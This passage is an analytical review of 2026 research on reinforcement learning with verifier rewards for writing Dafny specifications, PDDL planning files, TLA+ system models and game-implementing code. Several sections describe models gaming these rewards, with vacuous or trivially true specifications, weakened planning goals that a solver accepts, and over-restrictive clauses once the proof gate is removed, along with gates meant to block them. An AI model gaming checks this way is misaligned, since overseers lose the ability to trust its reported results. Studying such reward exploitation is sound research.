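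Such programs are hard to specify because each function's specification must guarantee what the next function needs. If one function returns an index and another uses it to read an array, the first function's specification must keep the index within bounds. Otherwise the second function's precondition fails, even if the code never reads outside the array. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark in more detail, with programs of two to five functions. Its project page reports 99 per cent for correct syntax and 7 per cent for verification across 13 models.

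On 300 of these programs, the 14B model verified about 42 (14.0 per cent) after reinforcement learning and about 25 (8.3 per cent) after SFT alone. Its specifications were at least as strong as the reference for 7.7 per cent of programs, compared with 4.7 per cent after SFT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the training specifications, verified 2.7 per cent.

So reinforcement learning helped on programs with a structure unlike those in training. But the comparison with SFT is uneven, because SFT used less data and compute. The SFT model never trained on the 4,500 programs used for reinforcement learning, even though all of them had reference specifications. SFT took less than 40 minutes on eight GPUs (under 6 GPU-hours), while reinforcement learning for the 14B model took about 36 hours on 64 GPUs of the same type (roughly 2,300 GPU-hours). Yan and colleagues had good reasons to keep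 SFT short, but the experiment can't show what SFT would have achieved with all 7,500 programs. It also lacks the filtered baseline, in which SFT continues on the model's own verified outputs.

### The ceiling set by a weak reference

The subset reward gives full credit to any specification at least as strong as the reference, so if the reference is weak, a weak specification can earn full credit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on a reference but note that the model can surpass it, as in the princess example. The reward doesn't encourage such improvements, however, because a specification that only matches the reference earns the same amount.

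Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, proposed a measure that needs no reference. Suppose that a method `Max` returns the larger of two integers, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least `a`. The following check asks whether this determines the answer:

```
method CheckMaxSpec(a: int, b: int)
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume m >= a;
  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == m;
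}
```

The first line of the body picks an arbitrary integer, the second assumes that this integer satisfies the postcondition, and the last asserts that it equals the result of `Max`. When Dafny checks the call to `Max`, it can use only the postcondition that the result is at least `a`. It can prove the assertion only if the specification allows only one output for each input. Here 5 and 6 both satisfy the postcondition when `a` is 5, so the proof fails. A specification that passes this check and also verifies is sound and complete for the inputs it covers.

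Many published specifications fail the test. In three older collections of Dafny programs, the share that passed was 76 per cent for DafnySynthesis, 61 per cent for CloverBench and 43 per cent for DafnyBench. Some failures may only mean that Dafny could not find the proof. But when Zeng and colleagues inspected 14 failures among 50 specifications written by experts, they found that 12 had postconditions that were too weak.

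Zeng and colleagues then applied the Re:Form method to their own, harder programs. They started from Yan and colleagues' 14B SFT model and rewarded it for matching or exceeding references that were known to be incomplete. On the validation set, 54 per cent of its specifications earned the reward, but almost none passed the equivalence check. They suggest that the SFT model had trained on overly simple problems and could not explore enough. The weak references are another likely cause, because specifications that were far from complete could still earn full credit.

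The equivalence check itself would be a poor reward for such a model, because nearly every GRPO group would contain only failures.

### How SpecRL builds wrong answers

SpecRL, the method of Huang and colleagues, instead measures how close a specification is to being complete. It uses negative tests, which are input-output pairs that the program cannot produce. A language model first proposes varied inputs, including some near or outside the limits of the precondition. Running the program on each input gives the correct output. The language model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as a value that is off by one. Because the program is deterministic, it can't produce any output other than the correct one for a given input.

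By default, each program gets five inputs with three wrong outputs each, and an average of about 12 tests per program remain after duplicates and faulty tests are removed. A second language model looks for weaknesses that the tests have missed and requests more tests if it finds any. The tests are finished before training and then stay fixed. Generating the test suites for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in language model fees.

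SpecRL checks a specification against a negative test without a proof. It turns the preconditions and postconditions into a function that returns true or false, and runs it on the wrong input-output pair. Lahiri had used the verifier for this step. In a comparison on ten programs, Huang and colleagues found that the verifier took eight times as long on average. However, the verifier can handle specifications that Dafny cannot execute, such as statements about all integers. SpecRL has to leave out programs with such specifications.

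Other requirements removed more programs, mostly ones whose methods were nested inside classes or could not run on their own. Of 15,906 verified programs translated from Python, 4,663 remained. SpecRL used 4,389 for training and 274 for validation. The method has therefore been tested little on object-oriented code.

### The four-stage reward

The total reward has four gated parts, following the progressive design of Re:Form:

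| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a Dafny program | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong pairs | 0.50 × share rejected |

The paper's example is a version of `Max` that returns −1 for an empty array. The first candidate specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. The second has no precondition and also guarantees that the result for a non-empty array is one of its elements. The code verifies against both, given suitable loop invariants.

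| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty array | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The first candidate rejects one wrong pair of four and earns

$$0.05+0.15+0.30+0.50\times\tfrac14=0.625.$$

The second specification rejects three of the four wrong outputs and gets a reward of 0.875. It accepts 99 for the empty array because it doesn't constrain the output in that case. Adding the clause `a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` would raise its reward to 1.

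Suppose a GRPO group contains two copies of each candidate. A reward for verification alone gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With SpecRL's reward, the scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so the stronger specifications have an advantage of +1 and the weaker ones −1.

The negative tests have much less influence when verification is rare. If one rollout in a group of eight verifies and the other seven only compile, GRPO gives the verified rollout the same advantage whether its reward is 0.625 or 0.875. The model therefore has to write verifiable specifications for a program fairly often before it can learn to write stronger ones.

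Two rules block obvious shortcuts. A candidate earns nothing if it changes the program or contains an `assume` statement, which tells Dafny to accept something without proof. It also earns nothing for a vacuous specification such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without the second rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed the proof would earn 0.20. Less obvious vacuous specifications probably get past the rule. For example, a postcondition that a list's length is at least zero looks like a real one, but it would earn only the 0.50 for verifying.

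The model never sees the tests, and the verification gate makes them difficult to exploit. Every clause has to be true of the program, so the model can't invent a false one just to reject a wrong output. At worst, it can learn which true clauses the tests usually reward and neglect others.

### A case where the subset reward stops too early

A case study by Huang and colleagues shows why a graded score can do better than a comparison with a reference. The method `findItem` searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference specification guarantees only that if the result is true, the name is in the list, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it.

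The program has eight negative tests. Two return true when the name is absent, and six return false when it is present. The reference rejects only the first two.

The model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added a postcondition requiring the function to return true if the first item matches. This was enough to make its specification stronger than the reference, so the subset reward gave it full credit. The specification rejected five of the eight wrong results but accepted the three in which the match came later in the list. The specification from SpecRL's model required the function to return true if and only if at least one item matches, and it rejected all eight.

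### SpecRL against SFT and a Re:Form-style reward

Huang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, starting from the SFT checkpoints that Yan and colleagues had released. To compare the two rewards directly, they also ran reinforcement learning with the same data, starting point and first three stages as SpecRL, but used the all-or-nothing comparison with a reference instead of the negative tests. This second run differs from Re:Form, whose main results also used an entropy bonus.

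The main test used 232 DafnyComp programs, which average 227 lines and almost six methods, compared with 61 lines and about two methods in the training programs. The next table shows percentages for the 7B model with eight attempts per program.

| Measure | SFT | Re:Form-style reward | SpecRL | SpecRL's gain over SFT, points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 78.88 | 82.33 | 83.62 | 4.74 | 6.0% |
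| Verifies | 11.21 | 14.22 | 16.81 | 5.60 | 50.0% |
| Wrong pairs rejected | 21.35 | 19.98 | 27.00 | 5.65 | 26.5% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 6.47 | 7.76 | 9.05 | 2.58 | 39.9% |

The 50 per cent gain in verification means 39 verified programs instead of 26. The Re:Form-style reward reached 33, six fewer than SpecRL. Relative gains are even more misleading for the smallest model, at 0.5B, where SpecRL raised first-attempt verification by 203 per cent, from 1.19 to 3.61 per cent.

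The reward for stronger specifications also produced more successful proofs, even though stronger claims are harder to prove. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way Dafny checks calls. A method often fails to verify because the specifications of the methods it calls are too weak, so strengthening them makes the whole program easier to prove. The negative tests cover only one main method per training program, so the model would have to generalize from that method to the others, or learn to strengthen their specifications from the verification reward. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolates this effect.

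During training, a specification earns credit for rejecting wrong pairs only if it has verified, but the evaluation apparently has no such condition. If unverified specifications scored zero, the 7B model could not reject 27 per cent of wrong pairs while verifying only 16.81 per cent of programs. Some of the gain in wrong pairs rejected may therefore come from specifications so strict that they would also reject correct outputs. SpecRL also has an advantage because the test pairs come from the same procedure as the training reward.

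The comparison with reference specifications is better evidence because the competing reward trained the model on that measure. With one attempt, 5.87 per cent of SpecRL's specifications were at least as strong as the reference, compared with 3.02 per cent for the Re:Form-style reward and 2.93 per cent for SFT. With eight attempts, the two rewards differed by only three programs.

A second test used 107 of the longest programs from DafnyBench. With eight attempts, SpecRL verified 40.19 per cent, the SFT model 33.64 and the Re:Form-style model 32.71. With one attempt, the scores were 26.40, 22.43 and 24.77. SpecRL led on both benchmarks, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead of a few points is due to chance.

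As with Re:Form, the comparison with SFT does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both reinforcement learning runs continued for 20 passes through the training programs (about 1,680 GPU-hours for SpecRL on the 7B model), while the SFT checkpoint received no further training. The evidence that negative tests improve on a reference-based reward is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning improves on SFT.

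Larger general models were not far ahead on DafnyComp in this experiment. GPT-5.1 verified 22.84 per cent with eight attempts and rejected 26.33 per cent of wrong pairs, close to SpecRL's 27.00. But all the models had to write the whole answer without seeing any error messages. Systems that use Dafny's messages to repair their programs do much better on related tasks. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7 per cent verification success on DafnyBench.

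### What happens without the gate or the tests

In tests with the 1.5B model, Huang and colleagues also removed one part of the reward at a time. The full method verified 4.42 per cent of programs with one attempt and rejected 22.24 per cent of wrong pairs.

Without the negative tests, the share of wrong pairs rejected fell to 19.11 per cent. The verification rate also fell, even though verification was now the largest part of the reward. This fits the idea that strong specifications help with proofs in programs that have several methods.

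Without the verification stage, the share rejected rose to 29.42 per cent, the highest of any version. But the verification rate fell below the SFT model's, which was only 1.72 per cent. The model had learned to write restrictive specifications without making them true. In the extreme case, `ensures false` rejects every pair, right or wrong. It earns 0.20 with the gate, but would earn 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.70 without it, unless the rule against vacuous specifications caught it.

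At this size, each part of the reward was needed to stop the model from exploiting the other. The negative tests took less time than the proofs, at 28 per cent of the time spent on Dafny's checks.

### Describing the code or the intention

Huang and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparing a specification with the program, so a complete specification of a buggy program describes the bug. Suppose a method meant to return absolute values returns −3 for the input −3. The intended specification, `ensures y >= 0`, fails verification and earns at most 0.20 under SpecRL's reward, while a specification that the output equals the input can earn 1.

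Yan and colleagues tested their trained model on six small examples, including a faulty method of this kind. For that method, the model wrote the intended postcondition and Dafny rejected the program, which would have alerted a programmer to the mistake. In one of the other examples, the model wrote a weaker postcondition and the program passed. Training on correct programs may preserve the useful tendency to write the intended specification, because that specification is usually accurate for those programs. A large share of faulty programs in the training data would teach the model to describe whatever the code does.

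A complete specification of correct code may still include details that nobody cares about. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a method collects the even numbers in an array. Its specification determines which numbers the result must contain but not their order, so the specification fails the equivalence check. That is a defect only if callers need the order. If the specification also fixed the order, a programmer couldn't later replace the method with a faster one that returns the numbers in a different order.

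When a model writes both the program and the specification, an exact match between them is also weak evidence that they fit the intended task. Zeng and colleagues asked models for both, and GPT-5 produced matching pairs for 2.65 per cent of their new problems, the highest share of any model tested. Many of these pairs matched only because GPT-5 had simplified the program, which then no longer solved the problem.

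Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, judge specifications against the intended task instead. They gave models the descriptions and reference solutions of the 164 HumanEval problems and asked for specifications in Rocq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A good specification had to accept the correct input-output pairs from the benchmark's tests and reject ten wrong pairs per problem, produced by deliberately altered solutions. Scores ranged from 1.22 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

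These scores probably understate how good the specifications were, because a language model had to prove that each specification accepted the correct pairs, and a proof could fail either because the specification was wrong or because the prover was weak. When Yang and colleagues first tried the procedure on 164 specifications written and reviewed by human experts, the best prover, also Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could complete all the proofs for only 50 of them (30.49 per cent). SpecRL avoids this problem in its negative tests by running the specification rather than proving anything about it, but its verification gate still counts every failed proof as a failure of the model.

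## Planning languages and system models, January to August 2026

In 2026, several teams trained models on the results of checking tools for PDDL and TLA+, two formal languages that describe a whole situation and how it can change. A Dafny specification, by contrast, usually describes what one method must return.

### A planning problem in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) splits a planning problem into two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold and the available actions. The problem file lists the actual objects, the initial state and the goal. This fragment shows one action from a domain file, followed by the main parts of a problem file:

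```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))

(:objects truck1 - truck paris lille calais - city)
(:init (at truck1 paris) (road paris lille) (road lille calais))
(:goal (at truck1 calais))
```

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Here the truck must drive from Paris to Lille and then to Calais. A plan to drive straight from Paris to Calais is invalid because the precondition requires a road between the two cities, and the initial state has none.

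A language model can write a plan for a problem that someone else has specified in PDDL. A validator such as VAL then executes the plan step by step, and if VAL accepts it, the plan solves that problem. The model can also write the PDDL itself from an English description and leave a planner such as Fast Downward to find the plan. The planner's success then shows only that the problem the model wrote has a solution. A model could therefore pass this check with PDDL that doesn't match the description, much as Yan and colleagues found that models passed Dafny's verifier with weak specifications.

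### Training on a plan validator's verdicts

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to write plans. They used 40,000 examples from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, keeping a fifth of them for validation. A classical planner wrote the reference plans, and VAL checked them. After three epochs (passes through the data) of SFT, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9 per cent of 1,000 held-out problems from the same domains, but it solved none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

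They then tried reinforcement learning with GRPO. Starting from the pretrained model gave them almost no rewards to learn from, so they started from a model that had been through one epoch of SFT and wrote 51.9 per cent valid plans. That model used a compact format without timestamps or parentheses, which a program converted back for VAL. GRPO sampled three plans per problem and scored each one from VAL's report:

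| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid and reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| The plan is valid as far as it goes but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| The plan has a syntax error or fails in some other way | 0 |
| An action's precondition does not hold | −0.1 |

In the last two rows, a plan that parses but fails at one step oddly scores below text that is not a plan at all, whereas the hierarchical rewards in earlier work gave credit for parsing. GRPO also magnifies the difference. If two of three plans break a precondition and the third doesn't parse, their rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the unparseable one gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as a valid plan would get alongside two equal failures. The model does not seem to have learned to write unparseable plans, since its plans in the unseen domains mostly had correct syntax. This is probably because SFT had already made syntax errors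 rare.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid plans to 80.1 per cent within half an epoch, or 1.5 epochs including the SFT. SFT on the standard format took three epochs to reach 82.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning saved no time, however, because each epoch took about five times as long as an epoch of SFT, even with two GPUs instead of one.

The two models also wrote plans in different formats, so the 82.9 per cent is not the best comparison. SFT for three epochs on the compact format reached only 72.2 per cent. The table gives percentages of valid plans, with the reinforcement learning results taken after a full epoch.

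| Test problems | SFT, standard format | SFT, compact format | Reinforcement learning, compact format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar domains | 82.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Blocksworld only | 90 | 4 | 92 |
| Satellite only | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| Parking only | 56 | 62 | 14 |
| The nine familiar domains other than Blocksworld | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning beats SFT in the same format by 5.9 points, but this lead comes entirely from Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks. SFT is 3.2 points ahead over the other nine domains. The Blocksworld score may be unstable, because it also went from 96 to 50 to 90 per cent over the three epochs of SFT on the standard format. Belcamino and colleagues ran each method once, so it's hard to say whether the compact format or chance caused the fall to 4 per cent.

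Three rollouts per problem is also very few. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, 73 per cent of its groups of three contain no valid plan, and the update from those groups depends entirely on small differences between failures. This may have contributed to the poor result on Parking. The paper also lists a top-k of 1 for sampling, which would make all three plans identical and every advantage zero. The model did change, so the actual setting was probably different.

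### Zero per cent in two unseen domains

In Rover and Briefcase, the models had learned something about how actions work. They gave actions the right types of object and seldom broke preconditions, but their plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The SFT models failed in the same way, so the reward can't be the main cause, even though a plan that wandered without breaking a rule could still earn 0.1 in training.

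Two more experiments suggest that, after SFT, the model's skill depended heavily on how the plans were written. Dropping the timestamps and parentheses lowered the SFT score by more than 10 points, although the plans' meaning stayed the same. When Belcamino and colleagues instead replaced all the names with arbitrary symbols that changed between problems, the average fell to 71.4 per cent, and the score in the Maintenance domain fell from 98 per cent to zero. A reward for valid plans removes the incentive to copy a reference plan, but it didn't help in the new domains.

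Neither method transferred here, although reinforcement learning did transfer in Chu and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments changed only one rule of a task the model had practised, while Rover and Briefcase have their own actions and goals. Ten training domains may be too few to teach planning in general.

The result is weak evidence about larger models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the same competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner, with 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini still solved 231. Gemini often recognised the domain from its structure alone, so this isn't a test on unseen domains. But in the four domains that it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems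 with the random names.

### Rewarding PDDL that a planner can solve

When a model writes the PDDL, the checker can detect different mistakes. Suppose the model formalises the truck problem but leaves out the road from Lille to Calais. No plan exists, so the planner reports failure. If the model instead adds a road from Paris to Calais, or sets Lille as the goal, the planner solves the easier problem and reports success. A reward for solvability therefore penalises mistakes that make a problem impossible but not those that make it easier.

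In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (August 2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues measured how much a model exploits this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write both PDDL files, using Fast Downward's verdicts and no human-written PDDL. They compared its output with reference files only for evaluation. To count as faithful, an output had to preserve the goal, the objects and their types, and the effects of the actions. The table gives percentages for four domains of PlanBench, a planning benchmark. Both prompting methods use the same 7B model without this training.

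| Method | Planner finds a plan | Also faithful | Unfaithful share of solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, up to six samples | 34.8 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Prompting, with repair from error messages | 49.8 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the planner's verdict alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Full method without its Judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Reinforcement learning on the planner's verdict alone produced more solvable problems but fewer faithful ones than sampling from the untrained model. The most common fault, a weakened goal, accounted for 38.4 per cent of the unfaithful outputs.

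The full method trains one network for three roles. The Actor writes the PDDL, and its reward is 1 if the planner finds a plan, plus 0.3 times a score from the Judge. The Judge learns to predict whether the planner will find a plan. If the planner fails, the Editor receives the planner's error messages and makes up to five repairs. Its reward is 1 for eventual success, minus 0.1 per repair. The Actor and Editor train with PPO. The Actor's first attempts solve only 46.2 per cent of problems, so the final score depends a good deal on repairs.

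Zhang and colleagues credit the Judge with keeping the model faithful, but it's not obvious why it should. The Judge is trained on the planner's verdicts and gets no information about faithfulness. A perfect Judge would reproduce those verdicts, and the Actor's reward would be 1.3 for success and 0 for failure. The actual Judge gave solved and faithful outputs an average score of 0.76, and solved but unfaithful ones 0.48. So it does help, but only because its errors in predicting the planner's verdicts are larger for unfaithful solutions. With those scores, the Actor's reward averages about 1.23 for a faithful solution and 1.14 for an unfaithful one. It would be surprising if such a small difference explained the whole fall in unfaithful solutions from 33.3 to 6.4 per cent.

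The ablations are also hard to reconcile. In one table, the Actor and Editor without the Judge have a success rate of zero on Mystery BlocksWorld, a variant of Blocksworld with obscured names. In another, the method without its Judge has 13 per cent faithful success in the same domain. The two results can't both be true of one model, and the paper doesn't explain how the two versions of the method differ.

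The evidence on shifted tasks is also weak, because there are no scores for the 7B model before training, so one can't tell how much of its performance came from the training. Without further training, the trained model scored 90 per cent on a logic benchmark, 48 per cent on planning trips and 40 per cent on scheduling meetings. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting scored 66, 8 and 34 per cent on the same tasks.

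There is no SFT baseline either. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SFT can be strong at a related task, writing only the problem file. Among files that parsed, SFT raised the planner's success rate from 9.7 to 80.1 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B and from 24.8 to 77.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 37.5 to 29.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The test problems came from the same 13 domains as the training data, with descriptions generated from templates.

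Their full training method adds direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The better output is always the reference, and the worse one is an altered copy that the planner either can't solve or solves with a much worse plan. The planner therefore runs before training, not during it. A copy with an easier goal would usually have a shorter plan, so it probably wouldn't qualify as worse. The pairs still teach the model to prefer the reference, but they don't specifically teach it to avoid weakened goals.

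Jiang and colleagues also tested their Llama model on 600 Mystery BlocksWorld problems not used in training. With repairs, and with Fast Downward doing the planning, it reached 87.3 per cent, whereas Belcamino and colleagues found zero. The difference may arise because a model that only has to describe a new domain's problems can leave the search to a planner. The 87.3 per cent figure counts solvable problems, whether or not they are faithful to the original task.

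The problem persists with stronger models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) required each problem file to pass a parser, a planner, VAL and a language model that compared it with the description. Files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often passed all four checks but matched the reference less often, especially on problems involving time or quantities. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the structural comparison with the reference can reject a different but equally good encoding.

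### A system model in TLA+

TLA+ describes systems whose parts run at the same time, such as the servers of a distributed database. The following definitions describe two processes, `a` and `b`, that must not use a shared resource together:

```
VARIABLES a, b

Init   == a = "idle" /\ b = "idle"
EnterA == a = "idle" /\ b = "idle" /\ a' = "busy" /\ b' = b
EnterB == a = "idle" /\ b = "idle" /\ b' = "busy" /\ a' = a
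LeaveA == a = "busy" /\ a' = "idle" /\ b' = b
LeaveB == b = "busy" /\ b' = "idle" /\ a' = a
Next   == EnterA \/ EnterB \/ LeaveA \/ LeaveB
Spec   == Init /\ [][Next]_<<a, b>>

TypeOK == a \in {"idle", "busy"} /\ b \in {"idle", "busy"}
Mutex  == ~(a = "busy" /\ b = "busy")
```

The symbols `/\`, `\/` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not", and `a'` is the value of `a` after the next step. `Init` describes the initial state and `Next` the possible steps. `Spec` combines them and allows steps in which nothing changes. The last two lines are invariants, which should hold in every state the system can reach.

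The model checker TLC visits every reachable state and checks the chosen invariants in each. This specification has three reachable states, because the processes are never busy at the same time. Deleting the condition `b = "idle"` from `EnterA` would let process `a` enter while `b` was busy. TLC would report a violation of `Mutex`, but `TypeOK` would still hold.

### TLA-Prover's four tiers

In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write TLA+ from English descriptions. Their hierarchy of checks has four tiers, and the last column gives the reward for each tier gained.

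| Tier | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The text does not parse | – |
| Silver | It parses but does not pass TLC | 0.1 |
| Gold | TLC visits every reachable state and finds no violation | 0.3 |
| Diamond | TLC also finds a violation after a small change to the invariant | 0.6 |

Diamond guards against empty specifications. A model could pass TLC every time by writing `TypeOK == TRUE`, so the Diamond test changes the invariant to try to expose this. It may, for example, negate one part, swap `=` for `≠`, or replace one constant with another. If TLC still finds no violation, the output stays at Gold.

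SFT used 1,053 Diamond examples. The resulting model passed TLC so rarely that GRPO would mostly have compared failures. Spencer and colleagues therefore changed the task to repair. They gave the model a broken specification from an earlier attempt, sampled four repairs, and rewarded each for the tiers it gained. A repair from Silver to Diamond earns 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Training ran for 160 steps on only 42 broken specifications.

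The test was to write specifications from scratch for 30 held-out problems, with one attempt per problem. A DPO model, trained from the same SFT checkpoint on pairs of outputs from different tiers, served as a comparison.

| Model | Parses | Gold or better | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After SFT | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 22 | 7 | 6 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 24 | 9 | 9 |

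GRPO's lead over SFT is five problems, from a single run of each. Further rounds of SFT didn't close the gap and lowered the Diamond count from 4 to 1, 0 and 1. The 42 broken specifications came with repaired versions, and SFT on those repairs would have been a useful baseline for testing whether GRPO added anything, but it is missing.

The 30 test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, with new module names, so the evaluation did not test the model on a different distribution. Even within that distribution, the gains covered only some problem types. The final model solved two of three problems in each of mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows, but none in communication, concurrency, transactions or puzzles. Most of its Diamond outputs followed one template, with a `TypeOK` invariant and a few simple actions. Although GRPO had trained the model to repair specifications,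 it solved no additional problems when it was given TLC's error messages and allowed to repair its failures.

As described, the Diamond test would pass some invariants that are always true. Changing `a = a` to `a ≠ a` makes TLC report a violation immediately, so this empty invariant could earn Diamond. The test does catch some empty invariants, including one from the DPO model, but the GRPO model's equal Gold and Diamond counts are only modest evidence that it wrote none.

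An invariant can also be true without ruling out the error that matters. In the faulty version of the two processes, `a` can enter while `b` is busy. If the model declares only `TypeOK`, TLC finds no violation, so the output reaches Gold. Negating the first half of `TypeOK` then produces a violation, so the output reaches Diamond, even though both processes can use the resource at once.

### What TLC's approval leaves open

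In July 2026 much of the same team published a benchmark that treats such cases more strictly. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, collected 403 specifications that pass TLC, each with a configuration file that sets the constants and usually names the properties to check. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to write 100 of them from descriptions, and ran TLC on the 300 outputs with the original configurations. The share that counts as correct depends on the rules:

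| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| The prompt also supplies the names in the configuration, and the output passes TLC | 18.7% |
| The output passes TLC | 10.0% |
| It also reaches more than one state and checks more than the types of its variables | 4.0% |

The first row comes from a separate set of outputs. Many of the others failed only because the model used a different name for something, which is more a failure to match the configuration than a failure to model the system.

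The strictest rule in the table rejects 18 of the 30 passes. Nine described systems that never leave their initial state, and nine checked only a type invariant like `TypeOK`. TLA-Prover's usual template would probably fail this rule too.

Bisharat and colleagues also report 1.7 per cent on a further test, which deserves less weight. The test replaces each invariant with `TRUE` and counts the output as good if TLC then reports a failure. But an invariant that is always true can't be violated, so a failure would have to come from somewhere else, such as an initial condition that uses the same definition.

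Even a pass under the stricter rule covers only the properties named in the configuration, as the model defined them. A configuration can require `Mutex`, but if the model writes the definition, `Mutex` may mean less than its name suggests. TLC also checks a protocol only at the sizes it is given. TLA-Prover's tests typically used three processes, and a protocol that works for three may fail for four.

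Properties that nobody wrote down also go unchecked. The two-process example satisfies `Mutex`, but it lets `a` enter repeatedly while `b` waits forever. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wanted, and neither `Mutex` nor `TypeOK` covers it. Spencer and colleagues advise treating their model's output as a first draft for a person to review.

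## Four tiers of checks for programs that implement games, May 2026

Like a TLA+ specification, a game has an initial state and rules about which steps may follow. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to turn the rules of a game, written in English, into a Python program that implements it.

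Researchers call such a program a code world model, because a planner can use it to try out moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write these programs and gave them to a search algorithm, which matched or beat Gemini's own play in nine of ten games. They ran each program on tests taken from five recorded playthroughs and sent the errors back to Gemini, without training it, until every test passed. This worked for all five games without hidden information, but the program for the card game Gin Rummy still passed only about 78 per cent of the tests on the game's rules after 500 calls to Gemini.

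Serapio and colleagues wanted to replace this repair loop with training, so that a small model could write a working program in one attempt.

### The required functions

The prompt contains the rules, the permitted names for moves, an example playthrough and a list of functions to write. Apart from one that returns the players' names, every game needs these six:

| Function | What it returns | Example from tic-tac-toe |
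|---|---|---|
| `get_initial_state` | The state before the first move | An empty board |
| `get_legal_actions` | The moves available in a state | The empty squares |
| `apply_action` | The state after a move | The board with one more mark |
| `get_current_player` | Whose turn it is, or −4 if the game is over | 0 for the first player |
| `get_rewards` | Each player's payoff | 1 and −1 if the first player wins |
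| `get_observations` | What each player can see | The whole board, for both |

Games with hidden information need one more function, `resample_history`. It receives what one player has seen and done, and returns a full sequence of events that could have led there. Suppose a player in Leduc poker, which uses two jacks, two queens and two kings, holds a king and calls, and the opponent then raises. The function could return "deal a king, deal a jack, call, raise", or the same sequence with a queen or the other king in place of the jack. A planner needs such guesses because it can't search ahead without assuming something about the hidden cards.

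### The four tiers and their gates

| Tier | Weight | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 0.15 | The code compiles, and the functions exist and return the right types |
| Random play | 0.25 | The program behaves like a game when players move at random |
| Scenarios | 0.30 | The program gives the right result for short games written by a stronger language model |
| Hidden information | 0.30 | `resample_history` returns a game that agrees with what the player saw |

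The random-play tier checks that the program doesn't crash, that the same move from the same state always has the same result, that `apply_action` leaves the old state unchanged, and that legal moves exist until the game ends and not afterwards. These checks don't depend on the game's rules, so a program that implemented tic-tac-toe when the prompt described chess could pass.

Only the scenarios, roughly five per game, test the rules. Each is a list of moves with an expected outcome, such as who has won or whose turn it is. To check the handling of hidden information, the checker plays random moves, passes one player's record to `resample_history` and replays the returned moves from the start. These moves must be legal, reproduce that player's observations and actions, and account for the whole record.

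With $S_1$ to $S_4$ for the shares of checks passed, the reward is

$$R = 0.15\,S_1 + 0.25\,S_2 + 0.30\,S_3 + 0.30\,S_4,$$

subject to two gates. Random play counts only if the program passes the static tier, and the last two tiers count only if the random-play score is at least 0.5. Unlike most of the gated rewards for chip designs, this one gives partial credit within a tier as well as between tiers.

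Suppose that a poker program has tier scores of 1, 0.75, 0.2 and 0. It earns

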